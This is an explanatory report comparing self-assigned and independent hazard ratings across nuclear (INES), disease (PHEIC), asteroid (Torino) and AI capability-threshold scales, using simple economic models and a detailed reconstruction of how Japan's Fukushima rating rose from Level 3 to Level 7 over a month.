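# Self-assigned and independently assigned hazard ratings: how the choice of rater affects timing and credibility

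## Who assigns the number on each hazard scale?

A hazard rating is a public number or level that sums up how dangerous an event, object or system is. It helps people without technical training tell a minor event from a serious one, and gives countries common terms for describing it. After several accidents at nuclear facilities attracted international media attention in the 1980s, nuclear specialists looked for an equivalent of the familiar earthquake scales. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened the experts who developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990.

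INES has levels from 0 to 7. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) classes Levels 1 to 3 as "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 as "accidents", with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States is rated Level 5, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident Level 7. The rater assesses an event's effect on people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material inside a facility, and failures in "defence in depth", the successive safety provisions that stop a fault from becoming an accident. The highest of the three results becomes the rating. An event that only weakened the safety provisions can be rated no higher than Level 3.

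Disease outbreaks have a level but no number. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the treaty rules under which states report outbreaks. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that, among other things, is overwhelming health systems in several states or is at high risk of doing so.

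Astronomers use the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10, to rate possible asteroid and comet impacts. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. According to NASA, the rating depends on the likelihood of an impact and its consequences, but not on the time remaining before it.

AI developers have no common scale. Many of them instead set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies for their most advanced models and found capability thresholds in nine of the policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. OpenAI's thresholds are "High" and "Critical", Microsoft grades models from low to critical, and Google DeepMind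 defines "Critical Capability Levels". The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Designers of public scales deliberately leave out a great deal. Chesley and colleagues (2002), in a paper on a more technical asteroid scale, called it "appropriate, indeed necessary" to avoid complexity in a scale like Torino. INES rates large releases by the quantity of radioactive material that escaped, not by the doses people received, because a successful evacuation would otherwise make a serious accident look small. A reader who sees only the number cannot reconstruct such choices or the measurements behind them, and has to rely on whoever assigned it.

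### Six powers over a rating

The rater is the person or body with the authority to set the level. The other five powers over a hazard rating are writing the criteria, holding the evidence, publishing the level, revising it, and deciding what happens as a result. Different parties often hold these powers, so it is useful to separate them. A rater with full authority over the level may still set it late if someone else controls the measurements.

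| Power | INES | PHEIC | Torino scale | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Experts from member states, through the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency | WHO member states, in the IHR | Astronomers; the International Astronomical Union adopted the scale | Each developer, within outline rules in California and the EU |
| Holding the evidence | The operator of the facility, then the national regulator | The state where the outbreak occurs; WHO also collects reports from other sources | Observatories in many countries, which pool their measurements | The developer |
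| Assigning the level | The country where the event occurs, usually through its regulator and often on the operator's proposal | The WHO Director-General, with advice from outside experts | Impact-monitoring centres, including NASA's | The developer |
| Publishing it | The regulator and the operator at home; a national officer, through an IAEA website, abroad | The WHO Director-General | The monitoring centres | The developer |
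| Revising it | The same country | The WHO Director-General, after consulting the state | The monitoring centres, as new observations arrive | The developer |
| Deciding what follows | National authorities, on separate criteria | Each state; WHO's recommendations do not bind it | Governments and space agencies; the level binds nobody | The developer, under its own policy |

The four scales differ widely in the last of these powers. An obligation here means a burdensome action that a given level requires or in practice triggers. INES is designed to carry no obligations. The IAEA's public overview, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, warns against using the scale to trigger emergency response, and national authorities decide on evacuations from the state of the plant, the weather and similar factors. A PHEIC allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations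 on matters such as quarantine or exit screening at borders. These are formally advice, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. AI thresholds are the exception, because their sole purpose is to trigger action. Under the OpenAI policy that METR reviewed, the company may not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development.

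### How a nuclear event gets its level

The IAEA does not set INES ratings. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), the IAEA's guidance for national authorities, makes the country where an event occurs responsible for rating it. The procedure varies by country. The guidance lists good practices from countries that use INES extensively, where the operator usually proposes a level, or at least has a significant role, and the regulator must agree to it, even for Levels 0 and 1. Where there are many operators, as with users of radioactive sources, the regulator does the rating itself. Each participating country also designates an INES National Officer, who may make the final decision when the operator and regulator disagree.

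The National Officer also posts the event on the IAEA's website. Posting is voluntary, but the agency encourages it for events at Level 2 or above and any that attract international interest. The agency also trains raters on request and supports a standing expert committee, the INES Advisory Committee. The committee reviews reported events to find where the guidance needs clarifying. The IAEA states that the committee is not meant to provide an authoritative rating when an event occurs, and it strongly recommends that other countries refrain from "second guessing" the rating during an accident. No international body therefore has the official power to correct a level that a country has set too low.

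The member states that apply the scale also collectively control its criteria. The IAEA (2018) reported that over 70 participants from 51 member states and two international organisations met to review its draft revision of the manual, under a chair from the United States regulator.

In France, the operator proposes an INES level and the regulator assigns the rating, so the first number comes from the operator. The operator normally has two working days after detecting a significant event to declare it to the regulator, and must include a proposed level, according to *Quelques notions sur les événements significatifs* (2024), a glossary from IRSN, then the state's radiation-safety institute. A fuller report follows within two months. ASN, the regulator at the time, described itself in *The INES scale of nuclear incidents and accidents* as the body that rates events.

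In a recent minor event at the Cattenom nuclear plant, near the Luxembourg border, the operator EDF held the evidence, assigned the first rating and later revised it. On 9 May 2026 a worker found the inner door of an airlock open by a few centimetres. Plant staff concluded that nobody had closed it properly since November 2024, though the outer door had stayed locked throughout and EDF reported no consequences for people or the environment. Chronicle.lu's *Cattenom Nuclear Plant Reclassifies Safety Event as Level 1 Incident* (2026) reports that EDF declared the event as Level 0 on 13 May. On 4 November EDF told the regulator that plant management had reclassified it as Level 1, because the open door breached a permanent operating requirement. This upward revision is a reason not to assume that a rater with a stake in the result always keeps the lower number. However, the account comes from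 EDF's own communication, so any prompting by the regulator might not appear in it.

### From self-assigned to independent

A hazard rating is self-assigned if the party setting it caused, owns or is accountable for the hazard. It is independent if the rater neither owns the hazard nor depends on its owner for money, access or permission to publish. Most raters fall somewhere between these extremes.

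AI developers' ratings are the closest to fully self-assigned. A developer writes its thresholds, tests its own model against them, decides whether the model has crossed one, and chooses the safeguards. The thresholds are mostly verbal, so some judgement is unavoidable. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical risk, for example, depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to novices who want to create known threats. Legislation has begun to require thresholds, but developers still choose where to set them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines and assesses their thresholds, and to comply with it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers' policies also state intentions about outside oversight, and the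 procedures behind the policies differ between companies.

A national nuclear regulator falls between a self-rater and a fully independent one. Unlike a company that rates itself, it owns no reactor and can reject an operator's proposed rating. But it rates its own country's industry, belongs to a state that has to answer to its neighbours for an accident, and relies on the operator for most of the facts. Independence can also vary within the operating company. The IAEA guidance lists it as good practice that, where the operator does the rating, staff from outside operations should carry it out, for instance from quality assurance.

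WHO neither causes outbreaks nor governs the places where they start, but it depends on states for evidence. The World Health Assembly's amended rules require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO may also consider reports from other sources, but it must ask the state concerned to verify them before acting. It generally may not share a state's notification with other states until certain conditions hold, such as confirmed international spread or the declaration of a PHEIC.

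The Director-General must also consult the affected state before declaring. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, they follow a formal procedure involving the Emergency Committee, the outside experts who advise on whether an event is a PHEIC. The state cannot veto the result, because the Director-General makes the final decision. WHO therefore has independent authority over the level, but the affected state still controls much of what WHO knows, so WHO is only partly independent under the definition above.

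Torino ratings come closest to full independence because nobody owns an asteroid or is responsible for its orbit. Another reason is that astronomers share their observations, so a second group can recalculate the probability of an impact without asking permission.

### Timing and credibility

These arrangements can be compared on timing and under-rating. Timing is the delay between when the available evidence was sufficient for a level, which may be some time after the event, and when the rater issued that level. Japan took a month to rate the 2011 Fukushima accident at Level 7, but for part of that month it was uncertain how much radioactive material had escaped. Under-rating means assigning a lower level than the evidence available at the time warranted, or assigning the right level later than the evidence warranted. A rating that later proves too low is not under-rating if it matched the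 evidence available at the time.

Even in a simple case, it can be hard to decide when to start counting a delay. The door's position at Cattenom was known on the first day, but the plant's interpretation of its operating rules had changed by November. Counting from May gives a delay of almost six months, which is still within the period that the IAEA regards as ideal for reaching a final rating. To call the rating late, an outsider would have to show that a competent reading of the rules in May would already have led to a Level 1 rating.

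Credibility depends on whether a rating agrees with later findings and whether the public believes it. Agreement with later findings has to be tested differently on each scale. INES rates events that have already happened, so investigators can eventually compare a rating with the measured or modelled release. A Torino rating is a forecast. Richard Binzel, the MIT astronomer who created the scale, told Rayl (2005) that continued tracking almost always brings an object's level down to 0. The earlier level was still correct if it matched the odds at the time. A PHEIC is also partly a forecast, because it depends on the risk of further spread. For an AI threshold, the relevant later finding would be that another test drew out more ability than the developer's own tests did.

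The public can misunderstand or distrust an accurate rating. In Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, Binzel said that warnings of possible but extremely unlikely impacts had frightened people, "the opposite of what was intended". The astronomers therefore reworded the scale. The IAEA identifies a related difficulty in choosing who rates a nuclear event, because the operator may well know the most about the event but may not be the party people trust most while it is under way.

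Timing and credibility can also conflict. The agency wants a level as soon as the information allows, and it accepts provisional ratings, which a rater issues before the facts are settled and may later revise. When only the lower bound is clear, it suggests a statement such as "at least Level 3". But it warns that changing a provisional rating in either direction harms trust, and that frequent changes give the impression that nobody understands the situation. A rater who waits for certainty avoids revisions but risks rumours that an early statement might have prevented. This advice is based on the experience of national officials and a questionnaire to countries that use INES extensively, not on measurements of what the public believed.

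## Why would it matter who sets the rating?

A rater usually has to pick a level before anyone knows how serious the hazard is. The rater may give a high level to a hazard that turns out to be minor (a false alarm) or a low level to one that turns out to be serious (a miss). Two raters who read the evidence identically can still choose different levels if these mistakes would harm them to different degrees.

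### The threshold for raising the level

Suppose there are only two levels, low and high, and p is the probability that the hazard is serious. F is what a false alarm costs the rater, compared with correctly staying low. M is what a miss costs, compared with correctly going high. Raising the level is a mistake only if the hazard is minor, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving the level low has an expected cost of p × M. Raising it is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

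p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad for society as a false alarm, so that F = 1 and M = 9, society's threshold is 0.10. If the party responsible for the hazard (the owner) decides instead, with F = 4 and M = 3, the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57. Several things could produce such a difference. A false alarm may cost the owner sales, but competitors pick up some of them, so society's loss is smaller. A miss mostly harms other people, and the owner may pay for only part of the damage. A correct high rating is also expensive for the owner, so it has less to lose from a miss.

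The higher threshold delays the rating. Suppose p starts at 0.05 (odds of 1 to 19) and new evidence doubles the odds every day. After one day p is just under 0.10, and over the next four days it rises to 0.17, 0.30, 0.46 and 0.63. Society would raise the level after about 1.1 days and the owner after about 4.7. Neither has lied, and both would have given the same probability if asked on the third day.

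The gap is 3.6 days whatever the starting probability, because each rater acts when the odds pass F/M, and the owner's threshold (4/3) is twelve times society's (1/9). Odds that double daily take 3.6 days to grow twelvefold. If they doubled every hour, the gap would be 3.6 hours, and if they doubled every month, it would be more than three months. If the evidence stalled at a probability of 0.40, the owner would never raise the level. The choice of rater therefore matters more when evidence is slow or ambiguous.

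The evidence already met society's threshold for the high level on the second day, so the owner under-rated the hazard by delaying. An investigator who looked only for false statements would find none.

The threshold also affects what a reader can learn from the rating. A high rating from this owner implies a probability of at least 0.57, so it is stronger evidence of danger than a high rating from a rater who acts at 0.10. The owner's low rating is much less reassuring, because the probability could be anything up to 0.57. A reader who knew the owner's costs could take this into account, but still couldn't tell a probability of 0.05 from one of 0.50.

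A penalty for misses could in principle correct the owner's threshold, but it would have to raise M from 3 to 36 to lower the threshold to 0.10, and someone would later have to show what the owner knew and when. Obligations attached to the high level raise F and therefore raise the threshold, as does any trust that a rater expects to lose after a false alarm.

The rule leaves out that real scales have more than two levels and that a rater can revise a provisional rating. It also assumes that both parties agree on p. An owner who reads ambiguous evidence too hopefully would delay longer than calculated here.

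### Evidence that readers can check

Readers would depend less on the rater's threshold if they could see the evidence and judge the probability for themselves. An owner might publish even evidence that goes against its own interest. Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that, under certain conditions, even a monopolist with no repeat customers would disclose everything.

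In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may stay silent or make a vague statement, but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. If a box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best to print the true number.

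The same reasoning applies when a hazard's owner wants the public to think it is small. The operators with the smallest radioactive releases publish their measurements. The public then infers that the others had larger releases, which gives the lowest emitters among them a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the operator with the largest releases has nothing to gain by publishing. If it worked fully, self-assigned ratings would do little harm, because readers would assume the worst about any operator that didn't publish.

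Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party selects the data that a decision-maker sees. One of his examples is a regulated firm reporting to its regulator. He also pointed out that the result assumes a lot, because the decision-maker must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested modelling cases where nobody else can verify what evidence the interested party holds, but did not pursue the idea.

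*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies a version of this problem for company managers. If investors think a manager may have no news, managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Unraveling is then incomplete, and managers disclose only sufficiently good news.

A numerical example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious leak at a plant, and any sensor reading the operator has would show whether the leak exists. The operator publishes a clean reading and hides a bad one. If the public knows that the sensor was working, silence proves that there is a serious leak. If there was only a 50% chance that it was working, silence raises the probability of a serious leak from 5% to about 9.5%, because most silent operators have no reading to hide. That is just below society's threshold of 10%, so the public would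 not act. If there was a 90% chance that it was working, silence raises the probability to about 34%.

Outsiders gain a good deal from knowing which tests took place, even if they never see the results. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a state that reports no outbreak had none or failed to detect one, or whether an AI developer that publishes no result ran the test.

Unraveling is also weaker when readers have limited attention, and hazard ratings exist for such readers. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. The seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer is suitably sceptical and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but never learns what they are.

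Unraveling also depends on the sender knowing which news is good. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the example of a politician who is deciding whether to release old tax returns and may not know whether voters would prefer a high income or a low one. This uncertainty alone does not stop unraveling, because the politician can still work out which disclosures are best on average. But it shows that an owner may not always want a low rating. For example, an AI developer may want regulators to see its model as safe and customers to see it as powerful.

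*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer in roughly that position. A laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous. If it publishes a warning, outsiders can take precautions, such as patching vulnerable software, which reduces the risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this and withholds its findings more often.

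In one example that satisfies the model's conditions, a warning is worth 3 units to the laboratory and costs between 0 and 10 units to prepare, with every cost equally likely. The rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and when it does, an advanced laboratory loses 4 units and a less advanced one loses 1. The advanced laboratory expects to lose 2 units by warning, so it warns only if preparation costs less than 1 unit, which happens 10% of the time. The less advanced one warns 25% of the time. If 60% of the laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, only 37.5% of those that publish a warning are advanced.

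In this example, a subsidy to laboratories for reporting that raised the value of a warning from 3 to 4 would increase the two reporting rates to about 13% and 33%, but it would also lead the rival to speed up after two-thirds of warnings. Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall accident risk if preventing the accident is the laboratory's only reward for reporting. This result does not always hold when outsiders add a subsidy.

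Ding's model has not been tested against data. Its motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased AI model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### Statements that readers cannot check

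A rating often includes a judgement that outsiders cannot verify at the time, such as whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a better-informed sender's interests partly differ from the reader's, the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. It also shows that the reader does better when their interests are closer.

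Suppose a hazard's severity can be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. Readers want their response to match the severity, while the rater wants a response one point lower. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they want. If readers believed exact numbers, the rater would understate every one, so readers could not keep believing them.

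The most informative system that can last has two messages, "below 7" and "above 7". Readers respond to the first as if the severity were 3.5, the middle of that range, and to the second as if it were 8.5. When the severity is exactly 7, the rater wants a response of 6, which is equally far from both, and so has no preference between the messages. The rater prefers the first message at any severity below 7 and the second at any severity above it. Both messages are therefore honest, but readers get two levels instead of ten. With a bias of 0.2 points, a system with five messages could last. With a bias of 2.5 points or more, readers would learn nothing.

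As in the threshold example, the interested rater's low rating is vaguer, covering everything from 0 to 7. Sobel (2007) adds in *Signaling Games*, a survey of this literature, that cheap talk conveys nothing if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. An owner who lost nothing from a miss (M = 0) would be in that position, because the threshold would be 1 and the owner would never raise the level on uncertain evidence.

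*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical work assumes either that senders can withhold information but not lie, or that they can say anything, which is known as cheap talk. Most hazard ratings fall between the two. A nuclear operator's early estimate of a release is hard to check at the time, but investigators may later contradict it, so the operator has some reason to be careful. Astronomers can check one another's impact probabilities almost at once. A developer's judgement about its own model is closer to cheap talk as long as nobody else can repeat the tests.

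### The owner's better information

The main argument for leaving the rating with the owner, despite these results, is that the owner usually has the best evidence and has it first. An AI developer, for example, can test a model before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

In the threshold example, suppose an independent rater has the same costs as society but receives all the evidence later than the owner. If the delay is two days, the independent rater raises the level after 3.1 days, compared with 4.7 for the owner. If the delay is a week, it takes 8.1 days, and the owner would have warned the public sooner. The independent rater is faster only if the delay is less than 3.6 days.

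Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studied a more general form of this trade-off. A principal, the person with authority over a decision, can ask a better-informed but biased agent for advice or let the agent decide. The agent's advice loses detail, as in the cheap-talk example, whereas an agent that makes the decision uses everything it knows. Dessein found that letting the agent decide is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In some cases, giving the decision to an intermediary is best.

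Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is a possible objection to the common nuclear arrangement in which the operator proposes a level and the regulator must agree. But Dessein compared delegation with relying on the agent's word, and a regulator that can inspect the plant doesn't have to rely on the operator's word alone. An outside rater has less of a disadvantage when it can examine the evidence directly.

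That access is hard to arrange for AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that evaluations need data, logs and model access, most of which developers hold. Outside evaluators have also complained of very short deadlines. An evaluator with no financial tie to the developer but only a few days to work may produce a less accurate rating than the developer's own staff.

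A similar problem is finding raters who are both expert and independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent third parties audit developers, but warns that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few qualified auditors. It proposes safeguards that are standard in finance, including public registers of conflicts and waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits.

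### The interests of outside raters

An outside rater also loses something from false alarms and misses, but there is no reason to expect its losses to match society's. If the public forgets false alarms but a single miss could end the careers of the people responsible, the rater will set its threshold very low. Funding can have the same effect when a hazard that attracts attention also attracts money. In the example, a rater that shared society's losses but also gained half a unit from every high rating, right or wrong, would use a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.10.

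But dependence on the owner raises an outside rater's threshold. Suppose the rater shares society's values, but the owner will end its access after any high rating, and the rater values that access at 4 units. Losing access makes a false alarm worse for the rater, so F rises from 1 to 5, and makes a correct alarm less attractive, so M falls from 9 to 5. The rater's threshold becomes 0.50, close to the owner's.

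| Rater | F | M | Threshold | Days until it raises the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Owner of the hazard | 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 4.7 |
| Outsider who would lose access | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| Outsider who fears blame for a miss | 1 | 49 | 0.02 | 0 |

The outsider in the last row raises the level immediately, before society would want it to. Its high ratings are also weak evidence of danger, since it would issue one even if the probability were 2%. An outsider can therefore raise the rating too early or too late, depending on whom it has most reason to fear.

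AI evaluators have reason to worry about access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for legal protection. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer has agreed to them or commissioned and paid for them. In either case, the developer controls the terms, largely including what evaluators test and may publish. They therefore propose separating whoever pays for an evaluation from whoever conducts it. Field studies of auditors paid by the firms they audit are one way to test how much this separation matters.

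Control over publication matters even when the rater is free to reach its own conclusion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much to disclose when outside evaluators work inside a developer. Full confidentiality may make developers more willing to host a review, but outsiders cannot judge the review's quality, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix what it finds. One option is to let the developer correct factual errors and request the removal of sensitive details within a limited time, while the evaluators keep editorial control. The time limit keeps the developer from delaying a high rating indefinitely.

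## Why did Fukushima take a month to reach level 7?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and fuel in three reactors melted over the following days. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), issued four provisional INES levels within 32 days: 3, 4, 5 and finally 7, the highest. NISA did not own the plant, but it was only partly independent because it belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

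The government-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations later reconstructed how NISA reached each level. According to its *Interim Report* (2011), the director of NISA's office for nuclear incidents was responsible for the provisional rating, and an expert subcommittee was to settle the official level afterwards. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), supplied much of the evidence.

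| Date in 2011 | NISA's provisional level | NISA's basis | Other evidence or opinion at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 3 | Emergency cooling had failed | |
| 12 March | 4 | Radiation readings pointed to damaged fuel | Explosion at Unit 1; a NISA spokesman said a meltdown seemed to be under way |
| 14–15 March | Still 4 | | TEPCO reported heavy fuel damage in three reactors; the French regulator said 5 or 6, then 6 |
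| 18 March | 5 for each of Units 1, 2 and 3 | Severe core damage | NISA had not yet rated the release into the environment |
| Late March to early April | Still 5 | | Two government bodies had release estimates in the Level 7 range |
| 12 April | 7 for the three units together | Estimated release | |

### From Level 3 to Level 5

At 16:45 on 11 March, TEPCO told NISA that it could not inject water with the emergency cooling systems. The director chose Level 3, a "serious incident", because the plant had no safety provisions left and Level 3 is the highest rating for weakened safety provisions alone. Kobori reported in *Fukushima crisis initially categorized as 'incident,' not accident* that NISA officials did not at first think the events were serious enough to be an accident. That was a reasonable reading of the scale on the first afternoon, since nobody had yet reported a release.

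The next day the director moved the rating to Level 4, which applies when more than 0.1% of the radioactive material in a reactor core has escaped from the fuel. Level 5 requires several percent. After a hydrogen explosion wrecked the Unit 1 building that afternoon, NISA expected severe fuel damage, but the director had no measurement showing that several percent had escaped, so he kept the rating at Level 4.

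Stronger evidence emerged on 14 and 15 March. A second building exploded, and workers heard an explosion near the containment vessel of Unit 2. Radiation near one monitoring post at the plant reached about 12 millisieverts per hour, enough to expose a person standing there to about twelve times the public's yearly limit in an hour. TEPCO also published estimates that about 70% of the fuel in Unit 1 was damaged, 30% in Unit 2 and 25% in Unit 3.

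The director did not treat the TEPCO figures as grounds for Level 5, because they gave the share of fuel that was damaged, not the share of radioactive material that had escaped from it. Fuel can be damaged without melting, but this was a weak reason for a low rating. If "several percent" means 5%, Unit 1 would have qualified for Level 5 once about 7% of the radioactive material in its damaged fuel had escaped, and Unit 3 once 20% had.

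NISA announced Level 5 on 18 March. According to the Investigation Committee, the director based the rating on the explosions, the jump in radiation on 15 March and TEPCO's report of fuel damage. All of this evidence was at least three days old. Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, reported a different reason for Unit 1: radiation at the site boundary had exceeded a limit when operators vented gas from the containment vessel.

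The rating sheet that the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) issued that day helps explain the next 25 days. *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS and Fukushima Dai-ni* (2011) gives Units 1 to 3 each a 5 for damage to radiological barriers and a 3 for defence in depth, but lists people and the environment as "TBD", to be determined. Only that last criterion can produce a Level 6 or 7, because those levels depend on how much radioactive material has reached the environment.

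NISA had therefore established only a minimum rating. The public heard "Level 5", the same rating as Three Mile Island, when the evidence supported "at least Level 5". The IAEA recommended that kind of wording in its 2014 guidance, three years after the accident.

### The French rating

André-Claude Lacoste, who headed the French regulator ASN, publicly disagreed with Japan's Level 4 rating on Monday 14 March. He put the accident at Level 5 at least, and possibly Level 6, according to The Jerusalem Post's *French nuclear agency rates Japan accident 5 or 6*. The next day he said it was "very clear" that the accident was at Level 6, between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, according to The Jerusalem Post's *French nuclear agency now rates Japan accident at 6*. Reuters' *Nuclear agency rates accident at 6 of 7* (2011) reported that an American think tank said the same day that the accident might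 reach Level 7.

News reports show that Lacoste gave a range on the fourth day of the accident and settled on Level 6 on the fifth. His own account, in a history published by ASN (2023), is slightly more flattering. He recalls that he "immediately" declared Level 6 while the Japanese were still at 3 or 4, and that foreign colleagues treated his assessment as authoritative.

ASN had no instruments at the plant and based its first view on data from Japan, so missing data alone can hardly explain the difference between the two regulators on 14 March. ASN was willing to infer a level from explosions and radiation readings, whereas NISA's director wanted evidence that matched the wording of the criterion. ASN also risked less, because a French overestimate would not have embarrassed the government managing the emergency. Lacoste already had a low opinion of NISA's independence or competence, having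 led a 2007 IAEA review that called for an overhaul of the Japanese regulator.

ASN was right that Level 4 was too low, and Japan agreed within four days. ASN's Level 6 was closer to the final rating than any rating NISA issued in March, but still one level short. At that point, nobody outside Japan had published a release estimate that established Level 7, and most of the release was only just happening.

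### Twenty-five days at Level 5

Two groups in Japan were working on estimates of the total release. On 17 March NISA's director asked the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a technical body that supported the regulator, to analyse the reactors. JNES used a program called MAAP, which uses a reactor's design and readings such as temperature and pressure to calculate how much fuel has been damaged and how much radioactive material has escaped. JNES staff later briefed the director on provisional results from which he could have worked out the total release. He decided not to use them for a rating because many of the plant's readings were missing.

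The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a separate government panel, worked backward from measurements in the surrounding area to estimate the release. From 16 March it worked with researchers from the agency that had developed SPEEDI, Japan's system for predicting the spread of radioactive material. SPEEDI normally uses the size of a release to predict radiation levels in the surrounding area. No release figure was available from the plant, so the researchers calculated what release would have produced the measurements.

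At the beginning of April, the NSC was preparing to publish a figure above the Level 7 criterion. Kenkichi Hirose, a Cabinet Office adviser who had worked on the figure, gave it to NISA and proposed that the agency publish a new rating. The director asked JNES about its estimate again, and the staff told him it was still not accurate enough for an INES rating. But the estimate was several hundred thousand terabecquerels, in line with the NSC's result and about ten times the criterion, and this time he decided it was credible enough to use.

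On 12 April officials briefed the prime minister, the director notified the IAEA, and NISA and Hirose announced the estimates and the new level together. According to a Hiroshima Peace Media Center editorial, NSC members had reportedly told the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, in late March that they believed the accident was Level 7. If so, Edano had heard the right level roughly two weeks or more before the public did.

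### The release calculation

INES converts a release of several radioactive substances into the amount of iodine-131 that would have the same radiological impact. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion becquerels. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days, while caesium-137 takes about 30 years, and INES multiplies each becquerel of caesium-137 by 40. NISA's estimate was:

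1.3 × 10¹⁷ + (40 × 6.1 × 10¹⁵) = 1.3 × 10¹⁷ + 2.44 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁷ Bq

That is about 370,000 TBq, and caesium accounts for nearly two-thirds of it. NISA's statement, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), sets the result beside the NSC's figure and the release from Chernobyl:

| Release, in TBq | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Caesium × 40 | Total iodine equivalent | Share of Chernobyl |
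|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, NISA | 130,000 | 6,100 | 244,000 | About 370,000 | 7% |
| Fukushima, NSC | 150,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 | 12% |
| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,200,000 | 100% |

The INES manual sets Level 7 at a release equivalent to "more than several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131, but gives no exact cut-off. If the phrase means 50,000 TBq, NISA's estimate of the total release was more than seven times the threshold, and its estimate for iodine alone also exceeded it.

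That margin weakens the case for waiting. A rater choosing between levels needs only a rough figure, and the release would have had to be less than a seventh of NISA's estimate to fall below Level 7. JNES's staff were right that their number was imprecise, since NISA raised its estimate to 770,000 TBq in June after a second analysis with new data, but the revision did not change the level. However, the director had less reason to be confident about the margin when he had only one model and many missing readings than after the NSC had reached a similar answer by a different method.

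NISA also went from rating Units 1, 2 and 3 separately in March, each at Level 5, to rating them as one event in April, as the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) confirmed. Separate ratings in April would still have included at least one Level 7, so combining the reactors does not explain the higher level. The three reactors released a total of 370,000 TBq, so at least one must have released a third or more, about 123,000 TBq, which is well above the 50,000 TBq threshold. A reactor responsible for less than about 13% of the total would have been rated lower.

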